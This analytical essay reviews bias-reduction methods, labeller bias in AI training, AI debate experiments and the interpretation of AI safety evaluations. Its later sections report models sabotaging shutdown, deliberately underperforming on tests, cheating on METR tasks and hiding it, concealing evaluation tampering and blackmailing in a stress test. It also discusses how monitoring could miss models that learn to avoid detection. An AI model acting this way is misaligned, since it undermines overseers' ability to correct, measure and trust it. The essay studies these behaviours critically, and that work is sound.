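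Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, reviewed training studies that followed people for at least two weeks or tested them in a realistic new setting. They found 12 papers, and the racing study was the only one that met their standard for a new setting. They concluded that there was "insufficient evidence" that such training substantially improves real decisions. That conclusion was fair, but they understated the racing result by treating the 19% as the share of students whose decisions improved. They also objected that students might have learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses without becoming less biased in general. A trick that carries over from a detective game to a racing decision could still be useful to an employer. However, students in the racing study didn't rate welcome and unwelcome evidence, so it doesn't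 show that training reduces biased assimilation.

Games may work partly because they give people practice and feedback. According to a review by Korteling and colleagues, *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) found that the same game reduced bias more than a video did, and that the benefit was still there eight weeks later. But in another study in the review, people who watched a video unrelated to bias also improved when retested, though less than people who played games. Taking a bias test twice can therefore produce a small improvement that looks like a benefit of training.

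In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied experts who assess threats such as floods and wars for a European government. The training took about 40 minutes and included a short lecture on bias and a group exercise on the racing case. The 56 analysts and 116 master's students who completed tests before and after the training both showed less confirmation bias afterwards. But they took the second test the same day, and the study had no untrained group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Even after training, the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions.

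Longer courses may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a college class reduced several biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the reductions lasted at least 16 months. These effects are large and lasted much longer than any in the 2021 review, but a college class takes far more time than a game.

### Accountability and payment

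Some organisations try to make evaluators care more about accuracy by holding them accountable. Accountability helped in some of Tetlock's experiments, but O'Brien's participants became more biased when they expected to have to persuade others. Organisations should therefore tell evaluators that they will be held accountable before they see the evidence, and ask how they reached a verdict instead of making them defend it in public. However, O'Brien found no measurable benefit from checking procedures.

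Payment has a similar limitation. Wilson and others found that a prize for the best estimate did not reduce anchoring. An organisation can at least reward honest reporting by basing a bonus on the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely to be true can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she says 90%. This discourages her from exaggerating, but if wishful thinking led her to 70% in the first place, the bonus still rewards her for reporting that belief. The organisation also can't pay her until it finds out whether the claim is true.

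### Choosing a remedy

These studies measured different things, from the thoughts people listed to the decisions they made, so their effect sizes can't be used to rank the remedies. Nemeth's experiments and the one by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared real disagreement with a devil's advocate, but none of these studies compared blinding, critics and training with each other. Blinding is still the best first choice where it is possible, because an evaluator can't favour the answer she wants if she can't tell which judgment would support it. If she must see everything, a critic who really disagrees looks more promising than one assigned to disagree. Training can be added to either, but the racing study gives no reason to rely on it alone, since most of the trained students still chose to race.

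| Remedy | What it blocks | Best evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Judging evidence by whether it is welcome | Small 1984 experiment on the death penalty | A few minutes per judgment | No significant benefit in the 2023 registered report |
| Sequential unmasking | Case details influencing how an examiner reads an item | Indirect: police recruits judged evidence by whether it fitted their theory | Someone to control the file | Can hide context the examiner needs |
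| Analysis blinding | Choosing exclusions and corrections by their effect on the result | Fewer departures from plans than with preregistration | A separate data manager | Can't settle what counts as a fair test |
| Devil's advocate | Objections going unspoken | Better assumptions than dialectical inquiry in 25 groups | One person's time | No significant gain in solutions in Nemeth's second experiment |
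| Sincere dissenter | One-sided search for information | 201 employees and managers in groups of three | Conflict, and finding someone who disagrees | Unavailable when everyone wants the same answer |
| Adversarial collaboration | Rejecting a test after losing | Mainly the logic of committing in advance | Long negotiation | Unforeseen problems can reopen the dispute |
| Training | Building a one-sided case from habit | 58.8% chose wrongly, compared with 72.2% without training | 80 to 100 minutes per person | Most trained students still chose wrongly |
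| Accountability | Relying on first impressions | Tetlock's experiments, when people knew in advance | A reviewer's time | Expecting to persuade others increased bias |
| Payment for accuracy | Low effort and exaggerated confidence | The arithmetic of the Brier score | Bonuses, and finding out the true answers | A prize did not reduce anchoring |

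## Do people rate AI answers better when they weigh both sides?

Human feedback labellers can't judge an AI system's answer blind, because they have to read the answer that may sway them, but they can also read an argument against it before they decide. Finding a person to write that argument for every answer would be slow and expensive, while an AI system can write one in seconds. Researchers have therefore tested whether people judge AI answers more accurately when they see a case for each side.

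### How a shared bias gets into a model

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, describe how companies use labellers' ratings to train AI systems. Labellers compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Companies use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. They then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If labellers prefer answers that agree with their own views, the system learns to agree with people, whether or not they are right.

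Asking more labellers helps only if their mistakes are independent. In an invented example, nine labellers each have a 60% chance of picking the more accurate of two answers. The majority will be right about 73% of the time, and with 101 labellers that rises to about 98%. But if the less accurate answer flatters a belief they all hold, each might have only a 40% chance of picking the better one. The majority of nine will then be right 27% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2%, so paying for more votes makes the company more likely to train on the wrong label.

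### Labellers who answer a counterargument

Before chatbots became common, researchers studied this problem in crowd work, where people do small paid tasks online. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju had workers label biased text and compared the labels with the workers' opinions on the same topics. Someone who supports gun control, for example, may read a sentence slanted in favour of it as a statement of fact. The same researchers later studied ways to reduce the problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019).

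In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had workers respond to each other's arguments. The workers had to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. Under the guidelines, being born or working somewhere didn't count, but holding national office did. One sentence mentioned the United States and "Bush and his secretary of state". Workers had to infer that Bush held national office because he had a secretary of state, and therefore counted as having lived in the country.

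Some workers only gave an answer. Others also wrote a justification, then read an argument for the opposite answer and had a chance to change their minds. The first group was right 59% of the time and the second 71%. Part of the improvement seems to come from writing the justification, because the second group was already right 66% of the time before reading the counterargument.

The timing of the arguments may matter. In early tests, workers who saw arguments for both sides before answering were no more accurate than workers who saw none. Counterarguments can also mislead. With an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. Drapeau and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only workers who wrote relatively complex justifications, as measured by a readability formula. Reconsidering their answers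 raised these workers' accuracy from 63% to 78%.

With this filter, the full procedure reached 84%, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers. Adding more than three or four workers to the vote didn't help, because most workers were making the same mistake.

These results probably overstate how much counterarguments would help in ordinary labelling. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard, so there were many mistakes to correct. The right answer was also "true" for all 20, so anything that made workers more likely to answer "true" would have raised their accuracy, even if they got no better at telling true claims from false ones.

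In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) replaced the single counterargument with a live discussion between workers. They reported that this raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the same kind of task, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems. On a task based on the word game Codenames, which has many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. A worker in a live discussion can ask about the exact point she doubts, which a stored argument may not address.

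Schaekermann (2018) points out that this kind of research mostly assumed that every disagreement has a right answer. Labellers for AI systems also have to judge which of two poems is better, or how blunt a reply should be. On such questions, an argument can change a rating without making it more accurate. The crowd workers also had no reason to care whether Bush had lived in the United States, so their success is weak evidence about motivated reasoning.

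### A chatbot that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the idea on people judging a chatbot's answers. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, people were right only 55% of the time. They could then question GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for as long as they liked before giving a final answer.

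Recchia and colleagues tested the model on the questions beforehand, then gave each participant four questions, exactly three of which it had answered correctly. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The researchers based this step on the 1984 consider-the-opposite experiments.

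People who read both arguments gave the right final answer 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. In the planned tests, the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy or the probability that people gave to the right answer. Overall accuracy was 71%, significantly below the model's 75%, so participants would have done better by copying its original answers.

The arguments made people trust the model less. After the conversation, people who hadn't read them typically raised their odds that the model's original answer was right by a factor of about 5, compared with about 2.9 for people who had. Someone starting at 50% would end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. A company needs people to lose trust mainly in the wrong answers. In a planned test of whether the arguments did this, Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect.

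An unplanned analysis was more encouraging. When the model's original answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, and the researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. Two-sided arguments are meant to have this effect. But each person saw only one question that the model had got wrong, so the comparison involves 96 answers per group, and the result needs a replication designed in advance to test it.

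People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, people noticed contradictions in its responses, worked out the answer from information in them, or both. The rest included people who already knew the answer or seemed to have entered the right answer by accident. Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to question a model like GPT-3.5, but it would not reveal a wrong answer that the model supports consistently.

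Half the participants also knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI system became more accurate by imitating their way of questioning. Knowing this had no significant effect on their answers.

Bowman and others (2022) had reported that people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants did well by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That is a good strategy, but it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't and requires no skill at judging the model's arguments.

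### Why the Brier scores got worse

People who read both arguments were at least as accurate as the others, but their Brier scores were significantly worse. Recchia and colleagues explain that the others trusted the model more confidently, and the model was usually right.

As with listing counterarguments, lowering people's confidence improves their Brier scores only if they were overconfident. Someone who always sides with a model that is right 75% of the time, and can't tell which of its answers are wrong, scores 0.19 if she gives each answer a probability of 80%. Lowering that probability to 60% worsens her score to 0.21.

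The Brier score therefore partly measured whether people trusted the model as much as it deserved on these questions, which matters to someone who wants to use its answers. A company collecting ratings to improve the model also needs to know whether labellers can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the Brier score doesn't separate that ability from overall trust.

### Twenty minutes of research

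Participants in that experiment couldn't look anything up. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers each answer 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research.

Half of them also got a list of research questions written by GPT-4. In one item, the task was to choose the best Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed by a single word. The list's suggestions were to look up both words, check the rest of the sentence, and ask whether a better translation existed. Such a list helps with checking an answer but doesn't give a full argument for the rival one.

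The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Among the first 67 participants, those who got the lists did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared among the other 39, who had somewhat different instructions and a bonus of $15 for each right answer. The lists probably failed partly because they weren't very good. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

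A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no sign that seeing a fairly accurate model's answers made people more accurate than searching for themselves.

After researching GPT-4's answers, people were on average more confident in them, including the wrong ones. If an answer is wrong, the evidence should on average lower a fair researcher's confidence in it, provided she judges correctly how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer were right and if it were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any claim in the explanation. But a wrong answer about surgery may describe the operation correctly and go wrong only in the last step of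 the explanation. A right answer would contain the same description, so confirming it has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's confidence in the answer.

Biased research may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 may have gotten questions wrong where the easiest sources to find are misleading, and those sources could have misled even people who searched fairly. Either way, the participants had no obvious reason to want GPT-4 to be right. Recchia and colleagues call the problem confirmation bias, and the study doesn't test motivated reasoning.

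### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied how people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong views. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

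Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, and that answer was right about half the time. The AI systems could cite reference sources in both formats. The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind.

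| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate ended 10 percentage points ahead of consultancy, a significant difference. Judges also had better Brier scores with debate (0.231 compared with 0.335), though they were overconfident in both conditions.

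According to the paper's abstract, debate improved accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. These figures are how much more accurate judges were after debate than after consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant. Compared with judges' accuracy beforehand, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The gap between debate and consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while it made sceptical judges more accurate. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on judges' beliefs was also not significant.

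Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy mainly because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer could talk them out of the right one. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of their final answers were right, compared with 60.9% among sceptical judges. A second AI system arguing for the right answer gives these judges a reason to keep it.

Debate seems to have protected right answers better than it corrected wrong ones. Among judges who were at least 70% confident at the start, 13% of right answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 27% after consultancy, in which judges heard from a single adviser. But 33% of their wrong answers became right after a debate, compared with 42% after consultancy, a difference that was not significant. Considering a rival interpretation matters most for people who firmly believe something false, and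 there is no evidence here that debate corrected them more often than consultancy did.

This is still the best of these studies on motivated reasoning, because the judges had opinions on the subject. But the camps were about equally accurate before they heard any arguments, so these claims may not have divided them much. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge was easier on claims she welcomed. To measure that, researchers would need to compare her answers on welcome and unwelcome claims.

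### The same judges with a better adviser

Rahman and colleagues recommend debate, while Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for two-sided arguments. The studies differ in subject, model and format, but a large part of the disagreement comes from comparing two-sided arguments with different alternatives. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, the consultant argued for an assigned answer, so a judge who always believed it would be right about half the time. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the chatbot gave its own answer, an arrangement researchers call open consultancy, and someone who always accepted its original answer would be right 75% of the time.

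People in the two studies reacted very similarly to a single adviser. The middle rows of this table are calculated from the published counts and percentages, and the last column combines people who read both arguments with people who read neither.

| | Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | Recchia and colleagues, first study |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser right | 49% | 75% |
| People right when the adviser was right | 84% | 82% |
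| People right when the adviser was wrong | 37% | 38% |
| People right overall | 60% | 71% |

The difference in overall accuracy comes almost entirely from how often the adviser was right. If the COVID-19 consultant had been right 75% of the time and judges had reacted to it the same way, the judges would have scored about 72%, slightly more than the 70% they scored after a debate. This is a rough estimate, because people would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right.

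Both comparisons are reasonable. Assigning the adviser's answer gives researchers as many cases with a wrong adviser as with a right one, so they can study both. It also fits the worry that an AI system might argue for something it has reason to think is false. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and others (2024) found that when the consultants were stronger models, judges agreed with them more and became less accurate.

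Open consultancy is closer to ordinary labelling, in which a model gives the answer it favours, and is also harder to beat. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern leading model in which any method of this kind had outperformed it. Their own version of open consultancy was fairly easy to beat, because nobody had trained the model to make its answers as convincing as possible.

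### When are two-sided arguments worth showing?

Two-sided arguments can help with a model's wrong answers and do harm with its right ones. Suppose they raise people's accuracy by *g* percentage points when the model is wrong and lower it by *l* points when the model is right. If the model's error rate is *e*, overall accuracy changes by

*e* × *g* − (1 − *e*) × *l*

This is positive only if *e* is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). With a hypothetical gain of 20 points and loss of 5, the break-even error rate is 5/25, or 20%.

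| Model's error rate | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40% | +5 points |
| 25% | +1.25 points |
| 20% | 0 |
| 5% | −3.75 points |

In this example, arguments that are very useful when the model is wrong add only 1.25 points overall at an error rate of 25%, the rate in the studies by Recchia and colleagues. An experiment with 192 people would almost certainly miss an effect that small. It can therefore show no overall benefit even if the arguments help a lot when the model is wrong.

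The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how often a consultant must be wrong for a full debate to be the better choice. Judges were right 70% of the time after a debate, 37% after hearing a wrong consultant and 84% after hearing a right one. Replacing the consultant with a debate would thus raise accuracy by 33 points when the consultant is wrong and lower it by 14 when the consultant is right, so debate improves overall accuracy if the consultant is wrong more than about 30% of the time. In the freelancers' study, an unplanned analysis found that the lists of research questions reduced people's trust in GPT-4's right answers and did not change their trust in its wrong ones, so such lists would not help at any error rate.

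The arguments also affect the gain and the loss. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

The rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate falls to *l* / (*k* × *g* + *l*). With *g* and *l* unchanged, a *k* of 10 lowers it from 20% to about 2.4%. Showing both sides could be worthwhile for a model that is right 95% of the time, even though it would make the labels less accurate overall.

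When labels are used for training, accepting a wrong answer may not do the same amount of harm as rejecting a right one. A labeller who accepts whatever the model says can't teach it anything about its errors, however accurate the labels are on average. But rejecting right answers also does harm by teaching the model to avoid them, so a company can't assume that *k* is large.

A company also doesn't have to show both sides every time. MicroTalk showed workers a counterargument only when someone had argued for the other answer, which saved money on easy questions and concentrated the arguments on questions where mistakes are more likely. This approach fails when all the labellers share a bias and nobody disagrees, so the company could also show both sides on a random sample of the unanimous answers and have experts check any that labellers then change.

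## Can rival interpretations improve the review of AI safety evidence?

Safety reviewers have to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use, whereas labellers judge single answers that an expert can often check. Much of the reviewers' evidence is test behaviour with several possible explanations. A model that interferes with a shutdown command might be trying to preserve itself, or it might have misunderstood its instructions. Unlike detectives, who can't rerun a crime, reviewers can often repeat a test with one detail changed and see which explanation still fits.

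### Who reviews the evidence, and what might they want?

Developers' own staff do much of the testing, and their employers usually want to release the product. Apollo Research, a British non-profit that designs tests of AI systems, warned in 2024 that evaluations need to be especially trustworthy when a decision not to release a system would cost a company a lot of money. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes this warning but also shows that developers' researchers can have reasons to look for alarming results. Aengus Lynch, lead author of an Anthropic study in which models resorted to blackmail in a fictional company, said he wanted to educate people about the risks with as shocking a demonstration as possible.

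Outside evaluators may hope to find dangers, since finding them is their job, but they also depend on developers for access. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and its report needed OpenAI's approval. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the process didn't change its conclusions. METR adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public therefore shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included the same note about approval.

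Evaluators can also favour reassuring conclusions without wanting to. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people paid to evaluate a model may assume it must be very competent and therefore expect it to be trustworthy.

AI systems now also do some of the reviewing. They have no careers or donors to worry about, but a conclusion someone else has already reached can sway them.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

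Some researchers think that AI systems have begun to scheme, that is, to covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

The ape-language researchers had strong reasons to want to succeed. Some raised the animals like children, and a talking ape would have made them famous. They collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

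The psychologist Herbert Terrace initially hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day act as an interpreter in the African jungle. When he recorded Nim's interactions with his trainers and analysed them statistically, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. He also considered a duller explanation, that the animals signed almost at random until they got food or tickles. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. Terrace published these results although they contradicted his earlier hopes, so wanting a particular answer doesn't always stop a researcher from testing the alternative.

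Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. Several of their examples involve rival interpretations. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and the models did so, which could simply mean that models follow instructions. In another, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, although the model might just have played badly. They do accept the cheating claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to alter the board in 74% of games.

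They also suggest a way to test whether a result seems worrying only because of its sinister framing. Suppose a model is told to reach its goal "at all costs" and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes avoids shutting down. Researchers could give it an equally contradictory pair of instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it is just as inconsistent about desserts, the original experiment shows how models handle conflicting instructions, and the shutdown scenario makes the result more alarming without adding evidence.

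Summerfield and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning because many of the researchers belong to a close-knit community that was already worried about advanced AI, but they don't measure it. Someone with good theoretical reasons to expect scheming would also read ambiguous behaviour as scheming, just as a fair reader with background knowledge trusts some studies more than others. The missing control conditions are a problem whatever the researchers' motives.

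### What the criticised researchers replied

Some of the researchers thought the criticism was too broad. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that he felt lumped in with the others, although Summerfield and colleagues had praised his study's control condition, in which models had no reason to think a conversation would be used to retrain them. Sören Mindermann, an author of the blackmail study, said the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests. He agreed that machine learning researchers need better training in experimental design, but thinks fast, less rigorous work is still needed because AI changes so quickly. His colleague Evan Hubinger said they had made it very clear that the blackmail came from a stress test, not normal use.

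People who welcomed the paper could have motives too. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, used it to argue that the tests were designed to grab headlines. Séb Krier, who accused most scheming papers of lacking basic rigour, works for Google DeepMind. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, writes in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that the paper's main recommendations are hard to argue against. He suspects people mostly disagree about how widely the criticisms apply.

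Another objection, which Summerfield and colleagues reject, is that scheming could be so catastrophic that reviewers should treat any sign of it as evidence. They answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how people assess evidence, and they are right, because the stakes can affect the decision instead. Suppose ignoring real scheming would do 100 times as much damage as a false alarm. A developer should then take precautions whenever the probability of scheming is above about 1% (1 in 101). A reviewer who thinks the probability is 5% can recommend precautions without exaggerating it to 50%.

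Some researchers choose a default interpretation in advance. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), an AI classifier reviewing real incidents had to assume an ordinary error whenever it was uncertain. This rule keeps doubtful cases from inflating the count, but it can miss real scheming. The researchers expect ordinary error to become a less plausible explanation for some behaviour as models improve, so a default that was sensible for older models could make reviewers too relaxed about newer ones.

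### Why did models resist being shut down?

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It reported that o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when instructed to allow it. Other models did this less often. Palisade presented the behaviour as resistance to shutdown, which raised the possibility that the models were trying to preserve themselves.

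Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a different explanation, which is that the user had asked for two incompatible things without saying which mattered more. The researchers recreated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. When the model didn't comply with an instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths task or save its progress.

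The researchers then changed the instructions. The table compares their results, from 1,000 runs of each version, with simplified predictions from the two explanations.

| Version of the test | If Gemini has a strong survival drive | If it is unsure which instruction comes first | Complied immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | Resists | Often resists | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | Resists | Sometimes resists | 84% |
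| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | Resists even more | Complies | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | 100% |

The first two versions can't separate the explanations, because both explanations predict some resistance. The last three can, and all three favour confusion. The researchers also tried these versions on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, and found no resistance in 500 runs of each.

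Google has an interest in a reassuring explanation of Gemini's behaviour. But the researchers chose tests that could have gone against them, particularly telling the model it would be replaced. They don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation, and they concede that more runs might produce some resistance. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would matter for a system that people use millions of times.

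In its own follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than their own, which they take as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. That explanation is only partly reassuring, since users can't be expected to find the perfect wording, and the researchers agree that ambiguous instructions could cause serious accidents.

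A commenter on the post proposed a third explanation. The model may work out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and resist for that reason unless an explicit instruction outweighs it. This explanation predicts the same result as confusion in every row of the table, so the experiments can't distinguish the two. The difference matters because a model that reasons this way might resist in situations its instructions don't cover. Researchers could test for this reasoning by giving a model a goal through training instead of instructions, then checking whether it still allows a shutdown that conflicts with the goal.

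### When should researchers stop testing?

Gerson and Aditya (2026) studied a similar problem in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*. They gave models an arithmetic test and a document saying that any model scoring above 50% would lose some of its knowledge instead of being released. DeepSeek's R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. It may have done so because it wanted to be released, or because it thought the user wanted a low score.

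When the researchers rewrote the materials to make the user's intentions clearer, R1's rate of underperformance fell from 60.5% to 4.2% and o3's fell from 31.6% to zero. Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion fully explains the behaviour. That may be too strong, because the rewriting also made the consequences of a high score less prominent, for example by marking that passage as for developers only. Even a model that would underperform to get released might therefore have been less influenced by those consequences.

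In a companion post, Aditya and Gerson report that a simpler clarification worked much less well. When they added a sentence explaining that the aim was to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In its written reasoning, R1 often acknowledged the sentence but argued that it should underperform anyway to be released.

Reviewers with different hopes could stop at different points in this investigation. Someone who expected scheming could stop at 34.9% and conclude that R1 kept underperforming even after a clear instruction, while someone who expected confusion could keep rewriting the materials until the behaviour disappeared. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning includes this kind of selective stopping. Researchers can guard against it by agreeing beforehand which wording counts as clear and which result would count against each explanation. Preregistration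 and adversarial collaboration, which Summerfield and colleagues recommend, would both help with this.

Changing one detail can also accidentally change another. In another of Aditya and Gerson's tests, models could cheat at guessing a secret number. Describing the task as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation reduced cheating from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual description also led the model to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The drop may therefore understate how much the serious framing increased cheating.

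A rival interpretation can attribute a different motive to a model without excusing its behaviour. In a further test, R1 read a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted tampering with an evaluation because of concerns about weapons. When the researchers later asked whether anything suspicious had happened, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It protected a human who had tampered for the same reason in only 7.4% of runs, although the two rates should have been similar if R1 had been acting on concerns about weapons. Aditya and Gerson tentatively conclude that R1 was instead staying consistent with what it took to be its own past behaviour, but it still deceived the user.

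### One model with three time horizons

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method the task forbids.

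| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

These figures measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures what the model achieves by any means, but real work may not have the same flaws to exploit. Leaving out the attempts is not neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

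METR said that none of the figures was robust, which was more useful than choosing one. A reader who saw only the first might have thought the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. With only the last, the reader would have thought it could do almost seven weeks of full-time work.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. That is a reasonable use of background knowledge, but a past trend can't show whether a new model has broken it, and OpenAI had a stake in the scores it supplied.

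METR also had to interpret GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour. The model cheated and sometimes concealed what it had done. METR found this partly reassuring, arguing that because OpenAI noticed and reported fairly obvious misbehaviour, it would probably notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

A reviewer can consistently treat reported misbehaviour as evidence that a company's monitoring works, provided she would treat a report of no misbehaviour as evidence that it doesn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives a 50% probability that the monitoring works. She thinks good monitoring has an 80% chance of finding misbehaviour in the next model and poor monitoring has a 40% chance. If the company reports misbehaviour, her probability should rise to 67%. If it reports none, her probability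 should fall to 25%.

A clean record could also mean that the model is better behaved. To tell these explanations apart, reviewers could plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch. METR says checking for evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

### Safety cases and recorded doubts

A developer can combine its test results in a safety case, a type of argument that engineers have long written for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Because the author has to argue that the system is safe, the format can encourage the same one-sided search for evidence that O'Brien found among people who expected to argue for a suspect's guilt.

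The standard warning is the *Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and so treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. He also criticised the outside adviser that was supposed to check the safety case. He knew about the crash when he judged the safety case, so hindsight may have made its flaws look more obvious than they were. Still, decades of flying were weak evidence against a fault that rarely causes an accident, because an aircraft with such a fault could have flown safely for a long time.

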